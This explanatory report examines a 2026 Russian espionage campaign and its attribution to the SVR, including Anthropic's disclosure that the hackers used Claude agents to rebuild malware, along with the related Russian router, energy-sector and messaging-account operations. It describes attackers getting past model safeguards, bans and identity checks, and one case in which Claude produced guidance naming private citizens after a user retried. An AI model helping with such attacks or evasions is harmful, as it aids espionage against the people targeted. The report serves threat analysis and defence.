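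The researchers did not attribute the hotel attacks to APT28 because they had found similar methods but no direct technical link, such as shared servers, reused code or a revealing mistake by an operator. They also noted that the domains and server addresses did not match APT28's earlier ones, and that reports on FrostArmada had not described attacks on hotel gateways, device code phishing or the abuse of automatic proxy discovery. In addition, FrostArmada had redirected only selected requests, whereas the compromised hotel gateways redirected everything.

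SecurityBrief Asia reported this caution accurately. CPO Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Hotel Wi-Fi Networks to Compromise Microsoft 365 Accounts* instead presented the researchers' findings as a similar campaign "linked to APT28", and wrongly treated it as separate from the one Microsoft had described. All four domains and all three server addresses that Capraro and colleagues published are also on Microsoft's list. The researchers had high confidence that one operator controlled the four domains, partly because the domains shared registration details.

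Microsoft acknowledged the resemblance to Forest Blizzard's DNS operation but gave no specific reason for ruling that group out. Microsoft publicly described the router campaign in April 2026, the month it was disrupted, and the hotel attacks began in early May. Another Russian team could have read about the method and copied it, or the GRU's hackers could have moved to new equipment after losing their routers, and the timing fits both explanations. The device code phishing and the new servers fit the first explanation better, but the GRU's hackers would also have needed new servers after the disruption.

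Older cases show why the GRU was a reasonable suspect. The 2017 attacks on business hotels were also the work of APT28, according to the security company FireEye, although its analyst Benjamin Read told Reuters that the company was "moderately confident" and did not yet have "the smoking gun", as Fortune reported. The 2026 targets would also suit the GRU, since a military intelligence service has an obvious interest in Ukrainian drones. But they do not rule out the SVR, because Western agencies reported in 2024 that the SVR was probably hacking Ukrainian targets to help Russia's war effort.

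A different Russian agency is therefore the most plausible alternative to the SVR. A contractor is also possible, and would be consistent with Microsoft's finding if the SVR had hired it. Imitation by another country is much less likely, because the imitator would have had to produce a convincing Russian-speaking operator and keep up months of operations against Ukrainian targets, with no assurance that anyone would notice the clues.

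### From Midnight Blizzard to the SVR

Several governments have identified Midnight Blizzard with the SVR, which makes this the best supported of the five claims. Governments can draw on intercepted communications and human sources that companies do not have, although they seldom publish this evidence.

These findings concern the group's earlier work, not the hotel attacks. Microsoft repeats the US and British attribution in its report on those attacks, but the attribution applies to the 2026 campaign only if Microsoft is right that Storm-2945 belongs to Midnight Blizzard.

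### How far the companies' findings are independent

Microsoft and Anthropic reached the same conclusion, but their evidence was not fully separate, so each adds less support to the other. In July, Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their "collaboration and support". In September, Anthropic described its attribution as consistent with public reporting and referred readers to Microsoft's work. Microsoft's conclusion may rest partly on information from Anthropic, in which case Anthropic was partly checking its findings against its own information.

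Neither company says what information they exchanged. Anthropic could have contributed only technical details, such as server addresses, and left Microsoft to identify the hackers. Their agreement is good evidence that the campaign took place, since each company observed it separately, but weaker evidence that the SVR was responsible.

Microsoft's account of an October 2024 Midnight Blizzard campaign had wider support. The hackers used files that open Remote Desktop, a Windows tool for controlling a computer from elsewhere. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard conducts large-scale spear-phishing campaign using RDP files* (2024), Amazon and Ukraine's government cyber response team also reported overlapping activity. For the 2026 hotel attacks, Capraro and colleagues separately reported on the compromised gateways but did not connect them with the SVR. Google tracks Storm-2945's phishing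 as UNC7005, separately from UNC6293, the group it connects with Midnight Blizzard. The two groups could still work for the same agency, since one agency can run several teams.

News stories that name the SVR do not add to this evidence where they repeat the two companies' findings.

### Sophistication as a clue

Investigators have often treated advanced, custom-made tools as a sign of a state, because few others could afford them. Anthropic argues that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", since AI can now do much of the skilled work. In its view, states now differ from criminals mainly in intent. As evidence, it cites a lone French-speaking hacktivist who breached at least 14 organisations.

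If Anthropic is right, GTG-20006's large toolkit and automated rebuilding of malware do not show that a state was behind the group. This barely weakens Microsoft's case, which does not depend on the hackers' skill. It does more to weaken a suggestion by Capraro and colleagues that redirecting every request might indicate a less sophisticated or less careful group than APT28, because a skilled team that left the set-up to an AI model might produce equally crude results.

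AI could also make it harder to recognise hackers by their code. Analysts sometimes link new malware to old because the programmer reused a routine or kept an unusual coding habit. A model can rewrite a program without those traces, and different groups using the same model may produce similar code. Microsoft does not report that CornFlake or ChocoShell shares any code with Midnight Blizzard's older malware.

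Intent helps distinguish espionage from extortion, but it doesn't help in choosing between Russian agencies, because the SVR and the GRU both want Ukrainian secrets.

### Official statements and Russian responses

By early December, no government was publicly known to have formally attributed the 2026 campaign to the SVR, or to have brought indictments or imposed sanctions over it. JackPoterz had not been publicly identified, and no security company was known to have disputed Microsoft's finding.

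Official silence so soon after the disclosure is only weak evidence against the attribution. The US government did not formally name the SVR as the SolarWinds attacker until the year after the hack. Governments may also be able to check any intelligence Anthropic shared with them against their own.

No substantive Russian response is known. Russia "vehemently" denied the accusations against APT28 in 2017, according to Fortune. A denial in this case would be weak evidence of innocence, because Russia would have reason to issue one whether or not it was responsible.

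### Evidence that could change the attribution

The most useful new evidence would be a direct technical link between the 2026 attacks and an earlier operation that governments have attributed to the SVR, such as a server the same people controlled in both. If Microsoft also published the overlaps it calls distinctive, a company with its own records of the attacks could test them without relying on Microsoft or Anthropic.

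Evidence about who carried out the attacks would be better still. Capraro and colleagues published a Gmail address that the attackers used to register their domains. Police with the necessary legal authority could ask Google for the account's log-in records and recovery details, although a careful operator would have left little there. Payment records for the Claude accounts might also help. If investigators could identify JackPoterz and show that the SVR employed or paid this person, they would no longer need to infer the SVR's involvement from similar methods.

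A server or tool shared only with APT28 would shift suspicion towards the GRU, especially if it dated from before the hotel attacks. Proof that JackPoterz worked for another agency would shift suspicion more decisively. If several unrelated people turned out to have used the Claude accounts, Anthropic would have to reconsider which thefts to attribute to GTG-20006, even if Microsoft was right about the hotels.

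## September to December 2026: the disclosure and the response

Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026 added three things to what Microsoft had already published: the thefts from drone companies, the bulk copying of WhatsApp conversations and Claude's role. The report gave much less detail about how Anthropic had found the group and what the company had done to stop it.

### What Anthropic did

Anthropic says it disrupted the activity, shared intelligence, and used what it learned from every case in its report to strengthen its safeguards. Its account of GTG-20006 does not mention a ban, but The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked the group's accounts, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that it banned accounts in each case. Both are very probably right,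 because Anthropic explains in its chapter on weapons that "disrupted" means it banned every account it could link to the people involved, though any account it failed to link would have stayed open.

Anthropic does not say which authorities or companies received its intelligence, or whether anyone warned the victims. In the case of the criminal group ShinyHunters, it says it worked with both victims and governments to repair the damage. This time it may have left the authorities to warn the victims, since a ministry is more likely to trust a warning from its own government than from a foreign company.

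The indicators of compromise are the part of the response outsiders can use directly, mainly to find break-ins they missed. They are less useful against new attacks because the group kept rebuilding its malware.

Anthropic does not identify any safeguard that it changed because of this group. Guru and colleagues described several changes in June 2026, after studying accounts banned for hacking. Anthropic had updated its classifiers, which are programs that screen requests for signs of misuse, to look for the techniques most common among the highest-risk users. It was also developing ways to recognise an agent carrying out many steps of an attack on its own. It had begun to block some requests to its most capable models immediately, including those for ransomware or mass data theft. Security professionals can apply to a verification programme if they need help with work that both defenders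 and attackers do.

The strictest protections apply to Fable. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Fable passes the cybersecurity requests it detects to a less capable model, and Anthropic keeps queries to Fable for 30 days to look for misuse. These protections would not have hindered GTG-20006, which used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Another case in Anthropic's report suggests that attackers notice which models have weaker safeguards. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, were trying to copy American models' hacking abilities into their own models. They gave up on Fable and switched to Opus 4.6 and another company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

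### What Anthropic left out

In the Chinese case, Anthropic said when it detected GTG-1002 and how long it spent mapping the operation. It gave no such details for GTG-20006, so nobody outside the company can tell how quickly it caught the group.

Other evidence helps date the group's access to Claude. Anthropic was helping Microsoft investigate the hotel attacks by 31 July. MiniPlasma, one of the tools that Anthropic lists, became public in May, so the hackers were probably still using Claude then. Microsoft first saw the group's AI-assisted phishing in February but does not name the AI. If it was Claude, the group had access for about three months or more. Anthropic may also have left some accounts open for a time to learn who the victims were.

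Anthropic also does not say how often Claude refused the group's requests. It says more about refusals in some other cases. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the requests were less direct. In a Chinese police case, Claude refused to write a report on people the authorities wanted to suppress, but when the user tried again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in that operation.

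Knowing how often Claude refused GTG-20006's requests would help explain what went wrong. Much of the group's work would have resembled ordinary requests, such as help with registering a domain or sorting a large collection of email. Repeatedly rewriting a program until no security product detects it is much harder to mistake for innocent work. If Claude rarely refused to do that, its safeguards had a serious gap. If it usually refused and the hackers persisted, Anthropic had a good chance to notice them early.

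Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia and does not explain how the group got access. The operators may have worked from another country or disguised their location, as two other Russian operations in the report did.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Describing how the hackers got past a safeguard would help other groups do the same, and an exact detection date might show the hackers which mistake exposed them. These reasons apply less to the number of accounts or refusals, which Anthropic gave for several other cases.

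### The missing figures on scale

The report has "largely been applauded by security experts", according to Martin. He found its analysis of several campaigns more thorough than the analysis in similar OpenAI reports. His main reservation was that it lacked overall figures on misuse.

Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 that it attributed to an effort by the Chinese company Alibaba to train its own models on Claude's answers. It published no comparable total for hacking.

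The nearest substitute is Guru and colleagues' study of 832 accounts banned over a year. It shows that GTG-20006's effort to hide its malware was typical, though its automation was not. About 84 percent of the accounts sought help with evading defences, more than for any other activity. In the second half of the period, requests related to phishing fell by 8.6 percent, while requests for help finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent. The researchers took this as a sign that more users had already broken into a network when they turned to Claude.

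The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much damage the user had done or could do. Traditional risk formulas multiply their ratings, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. Adding the ratings let the researchers give a high score to someone who had built working malware but found no victim.

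The average score was 46.8. Accounts that used Claude to move through a victim's network averaged 56.4, and GTG-1002 scored 100. Anthropic has not published a score for GTG-20006, although that group also used Claude to move through victims' networks.

The risk scores measure how concerning Anthropic found the misuse, and the researchers say the scores do not predict whether an attack would succeed. The rise in the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher is therefore not evidence of an equal rise in damage.

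The study cannot show how common operations like the Russian one are, because it covers only some of the accounts that Anthropic caught. It also treats each account as a separate attacker, although the September report shows that a group can have many accounts and that many people can use the same one. Its data end in March 2026, a month after the earliest firm date for the Russian campaign.

### Would criticism stop companies from disclosing?

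David Agranovich, a former Russia director at the US National Security Council who later founded Meta's team for disrupting threats on its platforms and now works on security at Google, worried about how the press would treat the report. In a post quoted by Martin, he predicted that some coverage would say Claude had been used for something bad without adding that the public knew only because Anthropic had investigated. "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop," he wrote.

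His reasoning depends on the fact that victims and security companies can see the malware and phishing pages but can rarely tell which model helped make them. An AI company that finds spies among its customers can usually ban them quietly. If publishing the case brings mainly bad headlines, a rival that says nothing will look safer, even if it has as many spies or has never looked for them.

The coverage was more mixed than Agranovich feared. Euronews used the headline "Russia used Claude AI for espionage, disinformation and drone swarms", which is close to what he had described, but credited Anthropic's report with the finding in its summary. Martin's headline was that Anthropic had caught the spies. InternetUA and Reuters, as carried by Internazionale, led with Anthropic disrupting the campaign.

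Anthropic's history is also some evidence against the prediction. After critics severely attacked its November 2025 report, the company published more cases with better evidence. But the critics mostly complained that the report revealed too little. A company can answer that complaint by publishing more, whereas one blamed for the misuse itself has a reason to publish less.

Agranovich works for another AI developer, which would also rather be credited for its disclosures than blamed for what they reveal. His employer's interest is not a reason to dismiss him, and he did suggest that governments might require disclosure, which companies do not always welcome. A legal duty to disclose would remove the advantage of keeping quiet. It could also specify what companies must report, such as when they detected a group and how many accounts it used, so that readers could compare companies.

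Some people doubted the whole report. The National (2026) quoted an unnamed X user who complained that "Anthropic says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeated it without asking questions. The complaint is too sweeping for the Russian case, where other companies had examined the hotel attacks themselves, but it is reasonable for the figures on the drone thefts and the North African identity records.

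Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how the report was received. WDBO noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that one of its researchers had announced his resignation two days earlier over concerns that AI developers were not acting responsibly. Anthropic said it published the report because it had a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse. It could sincerely believe this and still benefit from being known for catching the spies. But the report might also have worried investors, because Russian intelligence had apparently found Claude so useful.

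### Governments and other AI companies

Ukraine's cyber authorities do not appear to have responded publicly to the report. They may have had Anthropic's intelligence before September, but the company does not name the governments it informed.

CyberScoop reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had just accused Chinese AI companies of a different kind of misuse, systematically copying the abilities of American models. China rejected the accusation, according to The Next Web. Martin cites a June warning about hacking with AI from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance said that the most advanced models would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The warning came before Anthropic's disclosure and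 was not about this group.

It is still not publicly known whether the hackers also used OpenAI's models. OpenAI might have helped with the hotel investigation because it had found the hackers on its own service, or because Microsoft asked it to check.

Anthropic's report describes another case in which such cooperation helped. OpenAI told Anthropic about people in Kenya who had resumed a banned political influence operation on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic then searched its own service, found a related operation and removed the account.

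### What a ban achieves

A ban on GTG-20006 would have cut off the model that ran its agents. Malware rebuilding would have stopped until the hackers connected another model or did the work by hand. They would have kept their agent skills, which another company's agent could probably follow after some adjustment. The scheduled jobs that renewed stolen tokens could have continued if they were ordinary scripts.

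A ban could not remove the hackers from a stolen mailbox or a hotel gateway, and data already copied cannot be recovered. For an organisation with an intruder in its email, a prompt warning would be more useful than the ban.

Anthropic describes other cases with the same limitation. It banned the consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the system, which covers about 25 million SIM cards, kept working because it ran on local computers with a different model. In Yemen, a group developing guided weapons had already built simulation software that did not need Claude.

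Banned users can also come back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virus researchers covert access to Claude from countries where it is not available, and worked with partners to take down the networks the platform relied on. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform further. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts it linked to Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set of accounts.

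A Russian intelligence service has at least as much money and patience as the operator of that platform. Anthropic says it can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, including use from Russia, and it bans those who fail. This should stop many casual offenders but is less likely to stop the SVR, which has long rented its servers under false identities.

Bans still force the group to spend time replacing accounts, and each new account gives Anthropic another chance to detect it. The company often builds detections around how a banned user behaved, so that it can recognise the same person under another name. It did this with a Bangladeshi propagandist who had rotated through 29 accounts and whom it expected to return. GTG-20006 might be fairly easy to recognise if it came back with the same skills and phishing tools, but replacing them would use up some of the time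 that automation had saved.

The hackers could avoid all of this by downloading a model and running it on their own servers, where no AI company could ban them. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If that gap has stayed the same, by December the hackers could download a model about as good at hacking as the best closed models of May or early June, when the campaign was well under way. They would need suitable hardware and people to maintain it, but a state can afford both.

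Some of the attackers in Anthropic's report were already running their own models alongside Claude. They kept using Claude, which suggests that it still offered something their own models did not, and the people running the virus researchers' platform went to considerable trouble to regain access to it. As downloadable models improve, attackers will have less reason to risk using a company's service. If a group stops using Claude, Anthropic can no longer see its target lists and unfinished malware, and so loses the kind of evidence on which it based its September report.

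Nothing published shows whether Midnight Blizzard was still using AI when the security company CYFIRMA detected it in late November, or whose.

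## How the case fits Russia's wider operations against Europe and Ukraine

GTG-20006 was one of several Russian or Russian-speaking users described in Anthropic's September report. Some of the others worked for state media, one ran propaganda in the Central African Republic, one bought equipment for a Moscow design bureau, and the rest were freelancers or criminals. Anthropic mentions no link between any of them and GTG-20006.

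### The other Russian-linked users in Anthropic's report

Anthropic removed four accounts whose users were producing material for Russian state media. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, turned Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian-language articles and spread false claims about President Maia Sandu before Moldova's parliamentary election on 28 September 2025. Other outlets repeated the stories, which made them seem independently confirmed. One Telegram post that Anthropic could match to Claude's output had about 2,000 views. An employee of a state-owned broadcaster used Claude for captions and voice-over scripts, and at least one of these texts went on air.

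The user in the Central African Republic had Claude write pro-Russian and anti-French material, made to look like the work of local journalists, for a radio station in the capital, Bangui. Anthropic called this a "Russian state-directed covert operation" and judged the user to be a local coordinator for Politology, the organisation thought to have come under SVR control. It did not connect this work with GTG-20006.

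The team developing software for drone swarms began that work in mid-May 2026. It wanted drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision, and it trained its recognition software on Ukrainian combat footage. Anthropic reports tests in simulation and on circuit boards but none in flight. The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. Its members claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and two other Russian funding bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this and judged them to be freelancers, not a state entity.

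The buyer at the Moscow design bureau tried to get German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, through a distributor in China. The buyer said they were for civilian biomedical work, but in briefings to the bureau's director described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic thinks the bureau was buying for Russian government and defence customers, though it could not confirm this for every order.

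One of the criminals, a Russian speaker, stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The same person later attacked roughly thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. A separate group, whose members spoke Russian and Ukrainian, sold cheap access to a different model that they passed off as Claude, and stole the customers' login details.

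By Anthropic's account, the Russian state directed the Central African operation and owns or funds the outlets that the state-media staff supplied, but these people were spreading propaganda, not breaking into networks. Anthropic reports no state direction of the drone team or the criminals. Headlines that present all these operations as one Russian state effort are therefore wrong. Euronews, for example, presented Russia as the single user of Claude for espionage, disinformation and drone swarms, although its own summary says that "separate operators" ran the disinformation.

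A freelancer or criminal can still be useful to a state. When Britain imposed sanctions in July 2026, it said that Russian intelligence agencies had given criminals intelligence-gathering tasks. According to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, Russia also used passwords stolen with the criminal program Lumma Stealer to spy on targets around the world. Nothing published connects the criminals in Anthropic's report to such an arrangement.

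### Three services with overlapping targets

Most of the Russian state hacking against Europe and Ukraine comes from groups that governments or security companies connect with three services.

| Service | Main role | Hacking groups |
|---|---|---|
| SVR | Civilian foreign intelligence | Midnight Blizzard (APT29, Cozy Bear) |
| GRU | Military intelligence | Forest Blizzard (APT28, Sednit) and Sandworm |
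| FSB | Domestic security, with some spying abroad | Turla (Secret Blizzard), Static Tundra (Berserk Bear) and Gamaredon |

The Slovak security company ESET attributed to Russian groups roughly 40 percent of the state-linked hacking it tracked from April to September 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Russia-linked hackers intensify attacks as global APT activity shifts*. ESET also noticed that even the targets outside Ukraine had strategic or operational links to Ukraine. GTG-20006's choice of victims, which emphasized Ukrainian officials and drone suppliers, mostly fits that pattern.

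Official incident counts are much larger but not directly comparable. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, recorded 3,018 incidents in the first half of 2025, up from 2,575 in the previous six months. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, counted 4,875 in its *Threat Landscape 2025*, which covers July 2024 to June 2025. About 77 percent of these were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic to make it unavailable, and ENISA attributed only about 7 percent of the total to state-aligned groups. Such a count gives an hour's disruption to a town council's website the same weight as the theft of all a ministry's correspondence. Neither total covers the period when GTG-20006 is known to have been active.

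The SVR's hackers focused on targeting diplomats and gaining access to accounts. The security company Check Point reported in April 2025 that they had been sending European diplomats fake wine-tasting invitations that linked to malware since January. In August 2025 Amazon disrupted an operation in which they had hacked legitimate websites and redirected some visitors to a device code sign-in. The AI-assisted phishing that Microsoft dates to February 2026 and the hotel Wi-Fi attacks of May to July continued this work.

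### The GRU's router campaign

FrostArmada, the GRU router campaign that researchers compared with the hotel attacks, began months before those attacks. According to Microsoft, Forest Blizzard had been redirecting DNS requests from home and small-office routers to its own servers since at least August 2025.

Usually the hackers' servers gave the correct address, and the user noticed nothing. The hackers could still see which sites and services people looked up, which helped them decide whom to pursue. For a small number of targets, they gave a false address for Outlook on the web, Microsoft's browser-based email. They also intercepted connections to the servers of at least three government organisations in Africa. The browser warned these users that the site's certificate was invalid. If a user dismissed the warning, the hackers could read what passed between the browser and the real service.

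Microsoft identified more than 200 organisations and 5,000 consumer devices affected by the false DNS servers. Researchers at the network company Lumen found more than 18,000 affected routers at the campaign's peak in December 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Most were old models or badly out of date. Lumen said the main targets were email providers and government agencies, including foreign ministries and police. The two companies counted different things, and neither total shows how many people had their email read.

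The campaign was seriously disrupted in April 2026. Microsoft and Lumen published their findings on 7 April, and the FBI remotely removed the malicious settings from routers, according to the IT company Thrive. But correcting a router's settings does not undo the theft of a password or token, so intruders may still have had access to some victims' accounts afterwards.

The GRU's hackers had changed their methods quickly once before. Until August 2025 they used malware to control a small number of routers. Britain's NCSC then published a report on that malware, and Lumen's Danny Adamitis told Krebs on Security that the group dropped it the next day and began changing DNS settings on thousands of routers. The published accounts of the campaign do not mention AI. A team with another method ready could evidently respond to exposure within a day without the kind of automatic system that GTG-20006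 built.

Other GRU operations were more directly tied to the war. ESET reported in its survey of October 2025 to March 2026 that Forest Blizzard, which it calls Sednit, targeted the military, drone and logistics sectors. Sandworm, the GRU's main sabotage group, used wipers, which destroy data. ESET investigated more than ten incidents of destructive malware in 2025 that it attributed to Sandworm, almost all in Ukraine. It thought the group was probably trying to weaken the Ukrainian economy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacking Group Sandworm Deploys New Wiper Malware in Ukraine*.

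On 18 July 2025, Britain sanctioned three GRU units and 18 officers in response to earlier GRU activity (The Moscow Times, 2025). A year later it also sanctioned senior GRU leaders and a company called IMPULS, which it said had helped the cyber division of GRU Unit 29155 recruit hackers from Russian universities.

### The FSB's long-running espionage

The FSB's best-known hackers belong to its 16th Centre. On 13 July 2026 the EU publicly said that the centre controlled several hacking groups, including Turla, and named nine member states among the centre's targets. *Cyber / Russia*, the statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says the centre had spied on French government bodies since 2010 and on France's defence industry in 2025. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) adds that Turla had targeted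 email accounts at the Ministry for the Armed Forces since 2017.

Turla, which Microsoft calls Secret Blizzard, also manipulated traffic at internet providers inside Russia to put its targets behind false captive portals. All three services have therefore interfered with the networks their targets use. The FSB could do this inside Russia, where it has power over the providers, while the SVR's hackers had to break into hotel suppliers.

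The 16th Centre has also broken into routers, usually in organisations rather than homes. Agencies from 13 countries described the method in July 2026 in the NSA's *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting*. The hackers look for routers with default or easily guessed management passwords, then copy the configuration, which may contain more passwords. They sometimes exploit old flaws in Cisco equipment, including one that had gone unpatched on some devices for seven years, according to ITPro's *Russian hackers are using an old Cisco flaw to target network devices*. Energy, defence, health care and local government are among the sectors most at risk.

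Much of this work succeeds because somebody did not change a password or replace an old device. GTG-20006 gained a similar advantage from administrators' credentials at hotel Wi-Fi vendors, since control of one neglected device can expose everyone who connects through it.

### The attack on Poland's energy sector

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large combined heat and power plant. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, compared the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

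At the wind and solar farms, the hackers damaged the equipment that let the grid operator monitor and control the sites remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity. The heat and power plant supplied almost half a million customers. The hackers had been inside its network for a long time, stealing operational information and gaining access to powerful accounts. They then tried to run data-wiping malware, but security software blocked it. These details come from CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026).

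More than seven months later, investigators disclosed that the hackers had reached a second heat and power plant, which supplies 50,000 residents. They briefly shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system, but the plant's staff responded quickly and no customer lost heating. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) traced the intrusion to a private APN, a closed part of a mobile phone network that organisations use to connect remote equipment. A faulty configuration let any device on this network communicate with any other. CERT Polska believes this was the first real-world attack to reach industrial controls through such a network. It also found that the same configuration was common in Poland.

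#### FSB or GRU?

Investigators agree that the attackers were Russian but disagree about which intelligence service they worked for. CERT Polska found that the servers, routers and traffic patterns closely matched those of Static Tundra, which Western agencies place in the FSB's 16th Centre. Nobody had publicly attributed a destructive attack to this group before. The Hacker News reported that ESET and the industrial security company Dragos instead suspected Sandworm, with moderate confidence.

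ESET's case against Sandworm rests mainly on the wiper, which ESET named DynoWiper. It resembled a wiper Sandworm had used in Ukraine, particularly in how it treated small and large files. The hackers also distributed both programs in similar ways, although the distribution scripts shared little code. Sandworm has a record of attacking energy companies, including Polish ones. However, ESET noted that Sandworm had usually hidden its role in Poland, either by only spying or by making destruction look like an ordinary ransomware attack.

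Britain and the EU agreed with CERT Polska in July 2026 that the 16th Centre was behind the attack. They published no new technical evidence, but they may have had secret intelligence. In its report on the period to March 2026, ESET had still assessed that Sandworm was responsible, according to *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę*, a Polish news article from June.

The FSB attribution is better supported, because matching servers and routers are more direct evidence than a resemblance between two wipers. Another group could have copied Sandworm's methods from published research. Both attributions might also be partly right. ESET attributes only the destructive stage to Sandworm and says that another group may have carried out the earlier stages. The FSB's hackers could have gained access and the GRU's could have used it, though nobody has published evidence of this.

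The British statement says that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska gives a similar figure, almost half a million, but for heat customers, so the British statement either exaggerates or uses a different estimate.

#### How sabotage differs from espionage

Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft reports that GTG-20006 damaged a victim's systems or prepared to do so. The group took emails, conversations and designs, which are useful for as long as the victim does not know they have been taken. Spies have good reason not to damage anything, because they lose their access if the victim notices them, while saboteurs need to succeed only once and give up their secrecy when they attack.

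Preparation for sabotage can look like espionage for months. Before 29 December, an investigator at the larger Polish plant would have found stolen documents and misused accounts, as in an ordinary espionage intrusion. A defender who finds spies in a power company therefore cannot assume that they only want information. This matters less for a think tank's mailbox, because an intruder can't use it to damage physical equipment.

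Governments also tend to respond faster to sabotage than to espionage. Britain and the EU named those responsible for the Polish attack within seven months, on the same day that France published a finding about espionage going back to 2017. The sanctions announced that day were the EU's largest cyber package so far, according to EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026). Given these timelines, it is not unusual that GTG-20006's thefts had not been formally attributed three months after their disclosure.

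In *Testing Europe's Resolve*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI on 30 September 2026, James Coe and Aura Sabadus called cyberattacks on energy infrastructure the most credible Russian threat to Europe that winter.

### Signal and WhatsApp accounts

GTG-20006's takeover of WhatsApp accounts is part of a wider Russian effort to read officials' private messages. In February 2025, Google reported that several Russian groups were targeting Signal, an encrypted messaging app popular with soldiers and officials. Sandworm had helped Russian troops link Signal accounts on phones captured at the front to its own systems so it could keep reading the messages. That method required a soldier to seize an unlocked phone, whereas GTG-20006 worked entirely remotely.

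The warnings spread to western Europe in early 2026. In February, German security agencies said that hackers were approaching politicians, military officers, diplomats and journalists on Signal. In March, Dutch intelligence warned that Russian state hackers were targeting Signal and WhatsApp users, and said that Dutch government employees were among the victims. The FBI and CISA issued their own warning the same month.

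The hackers often posed as Signal's support service and asked for the verification code and PIN that protect an account, which they could use to register the account on their own phone. The owner then usually loses access, which reveals that something is wrong. GTG-20006 instead linked an extra device to the account, which gives the owner no such warning.

Several Russian groups hijack WhatsApp accounts, so a hijacked account is not by itself a sign of SVR involvement. The published warnings mainly cover how hackers got into accounts, with little about what they did with the conversations. Anthropic, however, saw GTG-20006 exporting conversations in bulk.

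### Other Russian groups' use of AI

In July 2025, CERT-UA reported an early Russian experiment with AI. Hackers had sent Ukrainian government bodies an email that appeared to come from a ministry official, with malware called LAMEHUG in the attachment. CERT-UA had moderate confidence that the GRU's APT28 was responsible.

LAMEHUG contained instructions in ordinary language in place of some of the usual commands. From a victim's computer, it sent these instructions to Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, running on the AI platform Hugging Face. Qwen turned them into commands, which LAMEHUG ran to describe the computer and collect documents. Google, which calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, said this was the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation.

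It is hard to see what the hackers gained. A programmer could have written such routine commands into the malware in advance. Having a model write them each time might make the program harder to recognise, but the infected computer then had to contact an AI service, which a defender could notice or block. The GRU's hackers may simply have been testing the idea.

GTG-20006 used Claude from its own computers to help prepare attacks, run commands and revise malware, and the finished implant could work without it. Victims therefore could not detect the implant by looking for suspicious traffic to an AI service. This arrangement also let Claude help with far more of the operation than finding files on one computer.

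Ukrainian officials saw signs of AI in other malware during 2025, including WRECKSTEEL, a program for stealing files from state bodies and infrastructure operators. That October, OpenAI reported that Russian-speaking criminals had used ChatGPT to help develop remote-control programs and password stealers. In 2026, Microsoft and Google found that Storm-2945, a state group, had used AI for a wider range of tasks, from phishing to malware.

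The trend extends beyond Russia. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) reported that attackers used AI in more stages of their attacks during the first half of the year than before, and that China-aligned groups were using it to improve exploits and write malware. In one case, an AI agent did its own reconnaissance and moved through the victim's network. GTG-20006 looks less unusual beside these cases than beside LAMEHUG, although Anthropic could see more of the group's preparations than investigators can normally recover from a victim's computer.

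### What continued and what changed

The group's aims were consistent with the SVR's operations before 2026. The group wanted the correspondence of ministries, diplomats and people close to Western policy, and it preferred stolen log-ins to expensive software flaws. It also tried to keep its access and collect information for as long as possible. Its interest in drone technology reflects the needs of the war, but the GRU was pursuing the same industry.

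Rebuilding malware after detection was not new either. ESET says Sandworm often makes small changes to its wipers, or replaces them altogether, so that security products will not recognise them. In the Polish attack, the hackers had prepared one version of DynoWiper on 26 December. When it failed on the 29th, they changed the code and tried again. That attempt also seems to have failed, and file timestamps suggest they finished a third version 53 minutes after the second. ESET's software appears to have interfered with all three.

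ESET does not mention AI in connection with these rebuilds, so speed alone does not distinguish GTG-20006. The more important difference is that its agents were supposed to test each version against security products before using it. Sandworm, or whoever attacked the Polish plant, learned that the new version did not work only when they used it inside the victim's network, with the defenders already alerted. Agents could also do this testing at any hour and for several tools, without taking programmers away from other work.

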